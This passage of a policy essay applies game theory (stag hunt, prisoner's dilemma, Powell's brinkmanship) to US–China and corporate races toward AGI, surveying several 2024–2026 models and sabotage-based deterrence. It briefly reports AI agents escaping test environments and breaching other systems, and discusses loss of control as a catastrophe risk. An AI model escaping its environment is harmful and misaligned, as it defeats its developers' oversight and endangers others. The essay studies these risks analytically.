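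A short calculation shows when one game turns into the other. Suppose the winner of the race gains W, the loser loses L, and a catastrophe costs each side D. If neither builds the AI, both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The probability of catastrophe is q whether one side races or both do, so q′ equals q. A side that races alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than 0 when

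q > W/(W + D).

Above this threshold, each side would rather stop if the other does, and the race is a stag hunt. Below it, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if both sides would rather stop together than race together. The threshold is Powell's formula for resolve with the loss from submitting set to zero. If W is 10 and D is 190, the threshold is 5 percent.

The harm from losing, L, does not affect the threshold, because fear of defeat gives a state no reason to race against a rival that has stopped. But L does affect how much the two sides have to trust each other. Suppose q is 10 percent, W and L are both 10, and D is 190. A side should stop if it thinks its rival is more than about 47 percent likely to stop. If L rises to 50, that figure rises to about 73 percent.

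Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND reached a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one develops AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops AGI with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk.

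A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game with the stag hunt's payoffs if c is larger. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 16 before the cost.

| Outcome for one country | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
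| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| Stays at the baseline alone | 34 | 19 |

If the rival accelerates, a country does best to accelerate too, whatever the value of c. If c is 10, its payoff is 50 from accelerating and 34 from holding back. If c is 25, the payoffs are 35 and 19. The advantage is 16 in both cases because c is subtracted from its payoff whichever it chooses. Fear of catastrophe can therefore change a country's choice only if the rival might hold back.

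Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds, with AGI arriving in any round by chance. Until then, each country earns interim returns from its AI. Both can now have reason to stay at the baseline pace even if the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that pace earns them enough before AGI arrives. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country that had to choose one pace for the whole race would need to earn about 0.67 more per round by staying at the baseline than by accelerating alone. This seems unlikely if faster developers sell better products. Countries that can respond to each other could instead stay at the baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerate for good. This can work if AGI is probably far off, both earn more in the meantime when neither accelerates than when both do, and each can detect what the other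 is doing.

### A pause in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find conditions in which a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all economically relevant work. Each can pause, which makes its system completely safe, or race, which gives it a speed advantage but a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C. In the winner-takes-all version, a rival's safe victory has a payoff of 0.

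Two thresholds determine what each state does. The lower one is the value of C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses. The higher one is the value above which it pauses even if its rival races. If the rivals are equal and a small lead counts for a lot (σ = 0.1 in the model), the formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
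| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. When a lead matters less (σ = 0.2), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning by less.

A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose C is 3, a lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning, and the laggard has only a 12 percent chance if both states make the same choice. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. Because the laggard knows the frontrunner will pause, it finds racing more attractive, and it races to raise its chance of winning to 38 percent.

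A state might pause alone in this model because pausing doesn't take it out of the race. When an equal rival races and a lead matters a lot, the pausing state still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its system would be safe. Its pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk of catastrophe. Pausing in this sense is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, and a treaty under which nobody built superintelligence would need a different calculation.

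The 15 percent figure is a judgment that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They argue that governments' estimates of the harm from losing control have been rising, and cite public letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But a government can set up a safety institute and keep racing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, acknowledges that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

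### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that no catastrophe is bad enough to stop the race. He models two states that are close to being able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. The follower gets a share S of its value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system is misaligned, each side loses D. The expected payoffs are

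Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state deploys when leading is better than following. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the value of AGI at which this begins:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

V = I/[(1 − 2S)π].

Under what Tan calls the cancellation effect, the size of the catastrophe does not affect when a state deploys, because the state expects to suffer it whichever side deploys first.

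The leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], and this second threshold does depend on D. The "suicide region" is the range of V between the two thresholds, where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If I is 10, D is 200, π is 80 percent and S is zero, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. If V is 50, the leader expects −10 and the follower −40, so each state tries to be first, though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D doubles to 400, the leader expects −50 and the follower −80. Leading is still better by 30, and the region now extends to 112.5.

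Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, citing Powell's models. A state that waits instead of striking first survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0 instead of −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe then appears only in the payoff of the side that acts. With S at zero, the threshold for acting becomes [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which rises with D. However, Tan's contrast is with a deliberate first strike, whereas the states in Powell's models compete by running a shared risk of a war that neither would choose to start.

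The cancellation requires the risk to be the same whichever side deploys, and Tan also considers what happens when it differs. Suppose a state believes that its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's only 70 percent. In the example with D at 200, its expected loss from following rises from 40 to 60, so it has more reason to go first. Tan calls the difference, D(π_self − π_rival), the "saviour premium". If both states think this way, the one that fears catastrophe more may rush more. The premium can also be negative. If the state thought its rival's system was 95 percent safe, it would expect −10 from either role and would have no reason to rush.

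Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. He defends this in his reply to Abraham and colleagues, arguing that they describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. Their payoffs partly support him, since c drops out of their comparison too once the rival has accelerated. But the payoff he gives the follower also assumes that waiting gains no time, because the rival deploys at the moment the state declines to. In his model, more time spent on safety research raises the chance that AGI is safe. A rival that was racing only because it expected to be beaten might use the extra time to make its system safer.

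The two accounts therefore differ on the effect of a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens governments. On Tan's account, it would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. In the stag hunt calculation, it could make mutual restraint an equilibrium just by raising both sides' estimates of q or D.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could require the leader to post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacked independent safety certification. Because only the leader would risk this money, it would not cancel out. To make the leader as cautious as a planner who cared about both states, the sum would have to be 2D, and Tan admits that no state or company could post that much against a global catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example with D at 200, the follower would have to receive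 about 44 percent of it.

### Firms in a crowded race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects the risk of catastrophe. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers that risk. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

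When more than a certain number of firms compete, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, but the firms race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that each firm may as well try to win, because others are racing and a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here it appears only when enough firms compete.

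Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the same critical number of firms. When there are few competitors, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms spend more of them on safety. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

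Unlike Tan's states, these firms slow down if a rival commits to a slower and safer approach, and all of them may be better off as a result. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. The rival's commitment has to be believable, because each firm has a reason to promise caution and then hurry.

### When one side stops

The models give different answers about whether fear of catastrophe can restrain a race because each builds in a different consequence of stopping.

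| Model | What happens if one side stops or slows down | Whether fear of catastrophe can produce restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | The risk stays the same unless the rival also holds back | Yes, if each expects it of the other |
| Roussel and colleagues | The risk falls somewhat even if the rival races | Yes, and sometimes by one side alone |
| Tan | The rival deploys anyway, at the same risk | No, unless the payoffs change |
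| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow down if the commitment is believable | Partly |

Some industry leaders have described preferences like those in a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, so they are limited evidence of what either company would do.

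In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and try to explain why coordination is hard. In their model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm. A firm that stops while its rival continues therefore loses ground without reducing the danger, and q′ is as high as q.

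Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2 percent but carries a 3 percent chance of disaster. If its rival has stopped, the firm should stop too. If both firms are still active and can observe each other perfectly, either can stop knowing the other will follow. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this case neither firm continues past the point where the added risk equals the added profit.

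This reasoning fails if firms are slow to notice when a rival stops. A firm that stops may fall behind before its rival notices and follows, and with long enough delays, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster. Faster detection removes those equilibria, but each firm may still wait for the other to stop first. Two firms that would both rather stop can also race to disaster if each thinks its rival is fairly likely to be a type that would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

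A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and resume development. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is less than 1, the fastest rate at which a firm can develop its AI. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α greater than β. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research allows.

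The result depends on the hazard rate of disaster if the firms race ahead of safety. Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profits. If the hazard rate is lower than this, the firms race. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it whether it races or paces. If the hazard rate is above this second figure, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

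When one firm is ahead, its pause reduces the danger for a while, because the follower can't advance the frontier until it has caught up. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what the follower does then. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then has to race because the rival won't stop, gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If the rival would also pace after catching up, the leader would do better to slow down.

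Companies can also hide their progress, since they use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between developing and deploying a capability, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks an understanding that both will pace themselves can then build a lead before its rival reacts. The table uses their formulas with α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5, a discount rate of 3, and a hazard rate that is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. In one unit of time, a firm racing at full speed multiplies its profits by about 7 if its rival stands still.

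| Hazard rate | Equilibria with no lag | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | Pacing can't last |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing only | Any length |

In the middle range, secrecy can make restraint break down even though both firms would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information can make a race more dangerous, but in their model each rival chooses its safety level only once, so learning that the other is close can only affect how far it cuts corners. Firms that can change course can also use the information to check that a rival is still holding back.

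## Whether an AI race is a contest of nerve

Powell gave two conditions for applying the theory of brinkmanship to a dispute. Both states must consider some outcome worse than giving in, and their efforts to get their way must raise the risk of that outcome. A race to build advanced AI could meet both conditions without being a contest of nerve. In a nuclear crisis, a state also uses the danger to make its opponent yield, yielding ends the danger, and the outcome depends heavily on how much danger each side will tolerate. An AI race may lack some or all of these features.

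*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that comparisons with nuclear weapons often confuse two different games, one about building the weapons and one about using them. Suppose that building them costs 1, and that a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. A state that builds alone gains 1 while its rival loses 2, and if both build, both lose 1. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by building, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Brinkmanship comes later, when both states have the weapons and can threaten each other with war. An AI race resembles the building stage, except that building the technology could itself cause the catastrophe.

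### Whether losing could be as bad as catastrophe

If a state thought losing the race was as bad as a catastrophe, its resolve under Powell's formula would be 100 percent. It would run any risk to win, and nobody would doubt its threats to do so, which would leave brinkmanship with no credibility problem to solve.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a state that assumes the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that considers being at a rival's mercy no better than human extinction. In this scenario, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one. It goes ahead because a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than 20 percent.

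The conclusion depends on treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. Holding back then carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and an 18 percent chance of defeat. If the state cares only about avoiding these two outcomes, it should hold back whenever defeat is less than about 44 percent as bad as catastrophe.

In a policy article for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that states will race even if catastrophe is likely because they see guaranteed defeat as worse. His formal model doesn't rely on this assumption. A state in the model that loses to a safe AGI gets a payoff of about zero, which is far better than ruin.

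In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives reasons to think that losing the race would be much less bad than catastrophe for a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. AGI would change this only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and Fearon doubts that it could do either. A threatened state could use decoys, hide submarines or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, and the attacker could not test its plan beforehand.

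If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race would keep its independence and the winner would gain less than many people expect. His argument is strongest on conquest. He expects AGI to make mass subversion and terrorism easier, and takes no position on the threat from AI systems that act on their own.

### Accepting a risk and not believing in it

A government that races shows resolve only if it believes in the danger and accepts it. If it races because it doesn't believe in the danger, good evidence might persuade it to stop.

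In September 2026, President Trump mostly expressed disbelief in warnings about AI. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The next day Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he didn't want to cede the American lead over China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He told reporters that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Two weeks later he compared the warnings to "hoaxes" and ruled out working with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

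Official American documents from earlier in the year give priority to the country's lead in AI but reveal less about what officials believed about the danger. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a White House framework of March 2026 that asked Congress to prevent state laws from conflicting with a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". In May, Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models because he thought it might endanger the American lead over China. He signed a weaker, voluntary version in June. The government could have made these choices whether it saw no danger or saw the danger and accepted it.

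Trump's position had shifted by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). China's brief account of the meeting added little detail. A president who saw no danger would have little reason to want guardrails, although he might agree to them for diplomatic reasons.

Chinese official texts take the danger more seriously. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the government's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on an "intelligence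 explosion", in which AI progress speeds up abruptly. It warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay is weaker evidence about Chinese policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. They may therefore be racing toward something they consider much less dangerous than the system the essay describes.

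The heads of American AI companies come closest to knowingly accepting the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (观察者网, 2026). OpenAI has continued to develop such systems. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a coordinated slowdown, though Trump and his allies call warnings about AI overblown or self-serving.

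Pausing alone is different from joining a slowdown that includes everyone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that believes its own warnings might do this because it thinks rivals would carry on and its pause would make the world no safer, or because it wants to protect its revenue. It could have either motive without hoping that the danger will frighten its rivals.

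### How far speed creates a shared risk

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Katzke and Futerman address those who expect superintelligence to win wars. They argue that to give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too quickly for any rival to keep up. Researchers would then have very little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might no longer work.

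Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. She worries about a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI and may miscalculate. Her concern is conflict between states more than misaligned AI, so she and Brundage could both be right. A short race might reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk that somebody loses control of an AI system.

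Both rivals share this risk, but each controls only part of it. In Schelling's chess game, by contrast, the odds on the die are fixed and a player can only stay or withdraw. An AI developer can improve its own odds by testing for longer, though it can't be sure how much testing is enough, and it can do little about a careless rival. Thorbecke describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and breached other systems. These incidents show that developers do not fully control their systems, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from haste.

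An AI race therefore plausibly meets Powell's condition about risk. The condition about catastrophe is harder to judge because it depends on what each government believes and how bad it thinks defeat would be.

### Danger as a means of pressure

The clearest difference between an AI race and brinkmanship is whether the danger serves a purpose. If someone discovered a cheap way to make advanced AI reliably safe without slowing its development, a government racing for military or economic advantage would welcome the discovery, because it could keep its speed without the danger. A government practicing brinkmanship would not, because it needs the danger to put pressure on its rivals. By this test, the danger in the AI race is a by-product of speed.

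The public statements fit this reading. To use the danger as a threat, an American president would have to persuade China that a hasty American project might kill everyone, and that the United States would continue it until China gave up its own. Trump denied that the danger was real and talked about staying ahead. Chinese texts cite loss of control as a reason for precautions, but don't use it to demand that the United States yield.

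Some company leaders have given almost the opposite justification for speed. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of "benevolent preemption", in which a developer joins the race because it thinks others would be less careful. Such a developer may be wrong to think its participation makes the world safer, but it isn't trying to frighten anyone.

Risk created as a by-product can still put pressure on a rival, as Schelling's example of nuclear alerts shows. Chinese leaders might see American haste, fear the result and offer concessions to slow it down, but they would have reason to do so only if concessions would reduce the danger. If they expect the United States to keep racing anyway, their fear gives them more reason to try to win.

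Disbelief in the danger could have some of the effects of resolve. A leader who sees no danger can't be frightened by a rival's speed, just as a blindfolded driver in a game of chicken can't be frightened by an oncoming car. A rival who knows this has to decide alone whether to swerve. The blindfolded driver may then win without knowingly taking a risk.

### What yielding achieves

In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union could end most of the danger by withdrawing its missiles. A state that drops out of an AI race leaves its rival free to continue, so some of the danger may remain. The gain from yielding depends on how far the risk after yielding, q′, is below the risk of continuing to race, q.

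The payoffs used earlier for a nuclear crisis show how much this matters. A state gains 10 by winning, loses 5 by losing and loses 140 in a catastrophe. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth

2.5(1 − q) − 140q = 2.5 − 142.5q,

and yielding is worth

−5(1 − q′) − 140q′ = −5 − 135q′.

The state should race if

q ≤ (7.5 + 135q′)/142.5.

The table gives this limit for three values of the yielding risk. The last column makes the catastrophe ten times as bad.

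| Yielding risk, q′ | Highest racing risk worth running, d = 140 | Highest racing risk worth running, d = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 10.5% |

The top row resembles a nuclear crisis, because yielding ends the danger. In that case, the state will run a risk of up to 5.3 percent. If the rival would create a 10 percent risk by itself, the same state will race at a total risk of 14.7 percent. The state is no bolder than before, but it has less to gain from stopping because the rival's risk would remain.

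If the risk of catastrophe is the same whether a state races or yields (q = q′), racing is always better, however bad the catastrophe, because the loss from catastrophe cancels out. This is Tan's result, and it doesn't hold if racing adds to the risk. If the risk from yielding is 5 percent, the state accepts up to 5 percentage points of added risk from racing when the loss is 140, but only half a point when it is 1,400. The prospect of a bad enough catastrophe can therefore deter a state from racing, provided that yielding makes it at least somewhat less likely.

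The limit also depends on the stakes. If Fearon's argument justified halving both the gain from winning and the loss from defeat, the limit in the middle row would fall from 10.0 to 7.5 percent. Tan's saviour premium raises the limit, because a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an extra reason to race.

The same payoffs can produce three different games, depending on the two risks. The next table assumes that if both sides yield, nobody builds the technology and each side gets 0.

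| Outcome for one side | q = 5%, q′ = 5% | q = 20%, q′ = 20% | q = 20%, q′ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 2.5 | −20 | 8.5 |
| Both yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4.6 | −26 | −26 |
| Yields alone | −11.8 | −32 | −6.4 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

When yielding doesn't reduce the risk, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of W/(W + D), here 10/150, or 6.7 percent. Neither game is a contest of nerve, because a side that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

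Two participants in a 2019 online discussion concluded that an AI race becomes a game of chicken only if one developer working alone would be much safer than two in competition. One had compared the race to a dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay and each keeps bidding to avoid paying for nothing. He expected each side to keep trading safety for speed. The other imagined that one side had raised its risk to 99 percent and its rival to 98 percent. The first side could promise not to build the technology, and the rival could then take its time and build it at a risk of about 1 percent.

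With the payoffs above, giving up in this way is worth about −6.4, while winning the race at a 99 percent risk is worth about −139. The first participant agreed that backing down could make sense, but said each side would want the other to do it first. Both would know that someone should yield, and each could try to hold out longer.

The example depends on the rival slowing down once its competitor is gone. This is plausible if the rival was cutting corners only because it feared losing. It is less plausible if the rival wants the profits quickly, has other competitors or doesn't believe in the danger. Slowing down also won't help much if nobody knows how to make the technology safe. Trump suggested in September 2026 that an American victory would help to address the risks of AI, but that depends on the winner using its lead carefully.

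### Partial progress on safety

In Powell's model, a moderately effective missile defense can make war more likely by encouraging its owner to take more risks. A partial advance in AI safety could have a similar effect. Suppose a rival is certain to race, the racing risk is 8 percent and the yielding risk is 1 percent. With the original payoffs, the state will accept a racing risk of at most 6.2 percent, so it yields and the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent.

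A new technique then halves both risks. The racing risk falls to 4 percent, which is below the limit of 5.7 percent, so the state joins the race. The chance of catastrophe rises from 1 percent to 4 percent, even though the technique works as promised. Both governments could understand this and still make the same choices.

The technique helps if the state was going to race anyway. With a racing risk of 8 percent and a yielding risk of 5 percent, the state races both before and after the discovery, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 8 to 4 percent. This case is closer to the present situation, in which American and Chinese developers are already competing. They could still speed up in response and lose some of the benefit.

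In Tan's formulas, better safety leads states to deploy AGI sooner, but it also shrinks the range of values at which they deploy it against their own interest. If deployment costs 10 and the follower gets nothing, states begin to deploy AGI when its value reaches 20 if it is 50 percent safe, and 12.5 if it is 80 percent safe. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 200, the same improvement in safety lowers the highest value at which a state deploys AGI against its own interest from 220 to 62.5.

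Missile defense also differs from AI safety in whom it protects. A missile shield over the United States would not protect its adversary, while a reliable method of controlling AI would protect everyone if both sides used it. A developer might keep the method secret to gain an advantage, but the developer would then be exposed to any AI its rival built without that method.

### Nerve, skill and computing power

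Fearon describes nuclear weapons as having turned conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches into auctions. The stronger wrestler may win even if he cares less, whereas an auction goes to whoever will bid more.

An AI race is closer to the wrestling match. Ferguson lists its limits, including computing power, chip factories, electricity, capital and a few hundred elite engineers and scientists. A country willing to risk destruction saves only the time it would have spent on safety, and it can't make up for a shortage of chips that way.

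Tolerance for risk decides an AI race only when the competitors are already close. Suppose one developer needs 20 months to build a system, including 4 months of safety tests. A second developer has less computing power and needs 30 months, including 6 months of tests. If the second skips all its tests, it finishes in 24 months and still loses to a rival that runs all of its own. If the second needed only 25 months with tests, it could skip them, finish in 19 and win.

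Even then, the more reckless developer wins by finishing first, not by making its rival back down. A wealthy developer can also be both faster and safer, whereas a state in Powell's auction has to stay in the crisis longer to win, and so has to run more risk.

### Threats against AI programs

The closest thing to brinkmanship in the AI race would be a threat by one nuclear-armed state to sabotage or attack another's AI program. The catastrophe both sides feared would then be nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence based on such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under their proposal, each state would refrain from an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because it would expect its rivals to respond with preventive sabotage.

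An AI race could have most features of a nuclear crisis if one state tried to force another to stop its AI project. The first state might begin with cyberattacks and go on to threaten missile strikes on data centers. Each step would raise the risk of a war that neither government fully controlled, and the target could reduce that risk by stopping its project. Unlike the danger of misaligned AI, the risk of war would be a way to pressure the target.

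Katzke and Futerman explain why a state might risk nuclear war. If it expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy its security permanently, it may prefer a limited attack, hoping that any resulting war will stay limited too. Suppose that losing the AI race would do the state 5 units of harm, a nuclear war would do it 140, and an attack has a 60 percent chance of preventing the loss. Attacking is then worthwhile if the risk of nuclear war is below about 2.2 percent.

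Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking such an attack. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have less reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard because a large project uses so much energy and equipment. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. On this account, a comfortable American lead reduces the pressure to neglect safety but gives China more reason to attack.

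Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects sabotage. In his simplest model of the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. This model is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a contest of nerve, because each side gains from sabotage whether or not it frightens the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

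The same is true of much real sabotage. A cyberattack that ruins a training run delays the project even if the target mistakes it for an accident. Nerve matters when the attacker can't stop the project directly and has to make the target give it up. That works only if the target knows it is under attack and what would make the attacks stop. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert, which would make them harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

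In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects to relying on these threats. He doubts that they are credible, that governments would have intelligence good enough to act on, and that anyone could identify a clear threshold for an attack. He also expects the threats themselves to be destabilizing.

The credibility objection is the least decisive. Carrying out a threat to bomb data centers inside a nuclear-armed country could be suicidal, but Schelling's answer was to take smaller steps that leave something to chance. However, Fearon points out that a nuclear-armed state can respond to coercion over vital interests by creating nuclear risk of its own. The threat would then work only if the target had less resolve or gave way for some other reason.

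Poor intelligence is a more serious problem. In the example above, the attacker was sure that its rival would otherwise win the race. If it had put the chance of that at only 30 percent, the largest risk of war worth running would have fallen from 2.2 to about 0.6 percent. A government that overestimated its rival's progress could therefore start a confrontation it would have avoided with better information. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

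It would also be hard to say what the target had to stop doing. Soviet missiles were either in Cuba or not, while AI progress is gradual and much of it has civilian uses. A demand to give up any "bid for dominance" would not specify how much computing power was too much. The target could keep each advance too small to justify an attack, and the attacker might have to act before it was sure there was anything to stop.

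Powell's theory also predicts that if one state clearly believed its survival was at stake and the other wanted only a commercial lead, the second would give way without a crisis. But if each thought it had more at stake, and neither could see how close the other was to success, both might hold out. Secrecy about AI would then make a crisis more dangerous by hiding which state had more resolve.

China might not want to threaten American AI projects. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. An attack would then destroy something China hoped to acquire. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

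Brundage proposes a narrower role for coercion. Governments would first agree on safety standards and ways to verify them. They would respond to violations in stages, starting with measures such as tariffs and chip restrictions, and would threaten military action only in extreme cases. This would make it clearer to the target how to comply, but it depends on an agreement that the United States and China have not reached.

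Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States instead prepare to withstand whatever happens in the race, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In the examples above, this would reduce the harm from losing. If that harm fell from 5 to 1, the highest racing risk worth running, at a yielding risk of 5 percent, would fall from 10.0 to 8.6 percent. The highest risk of nuclear war worth running to stop a rival's program would fall by a much larger proportion, from 2.2 to 0.4 percent.
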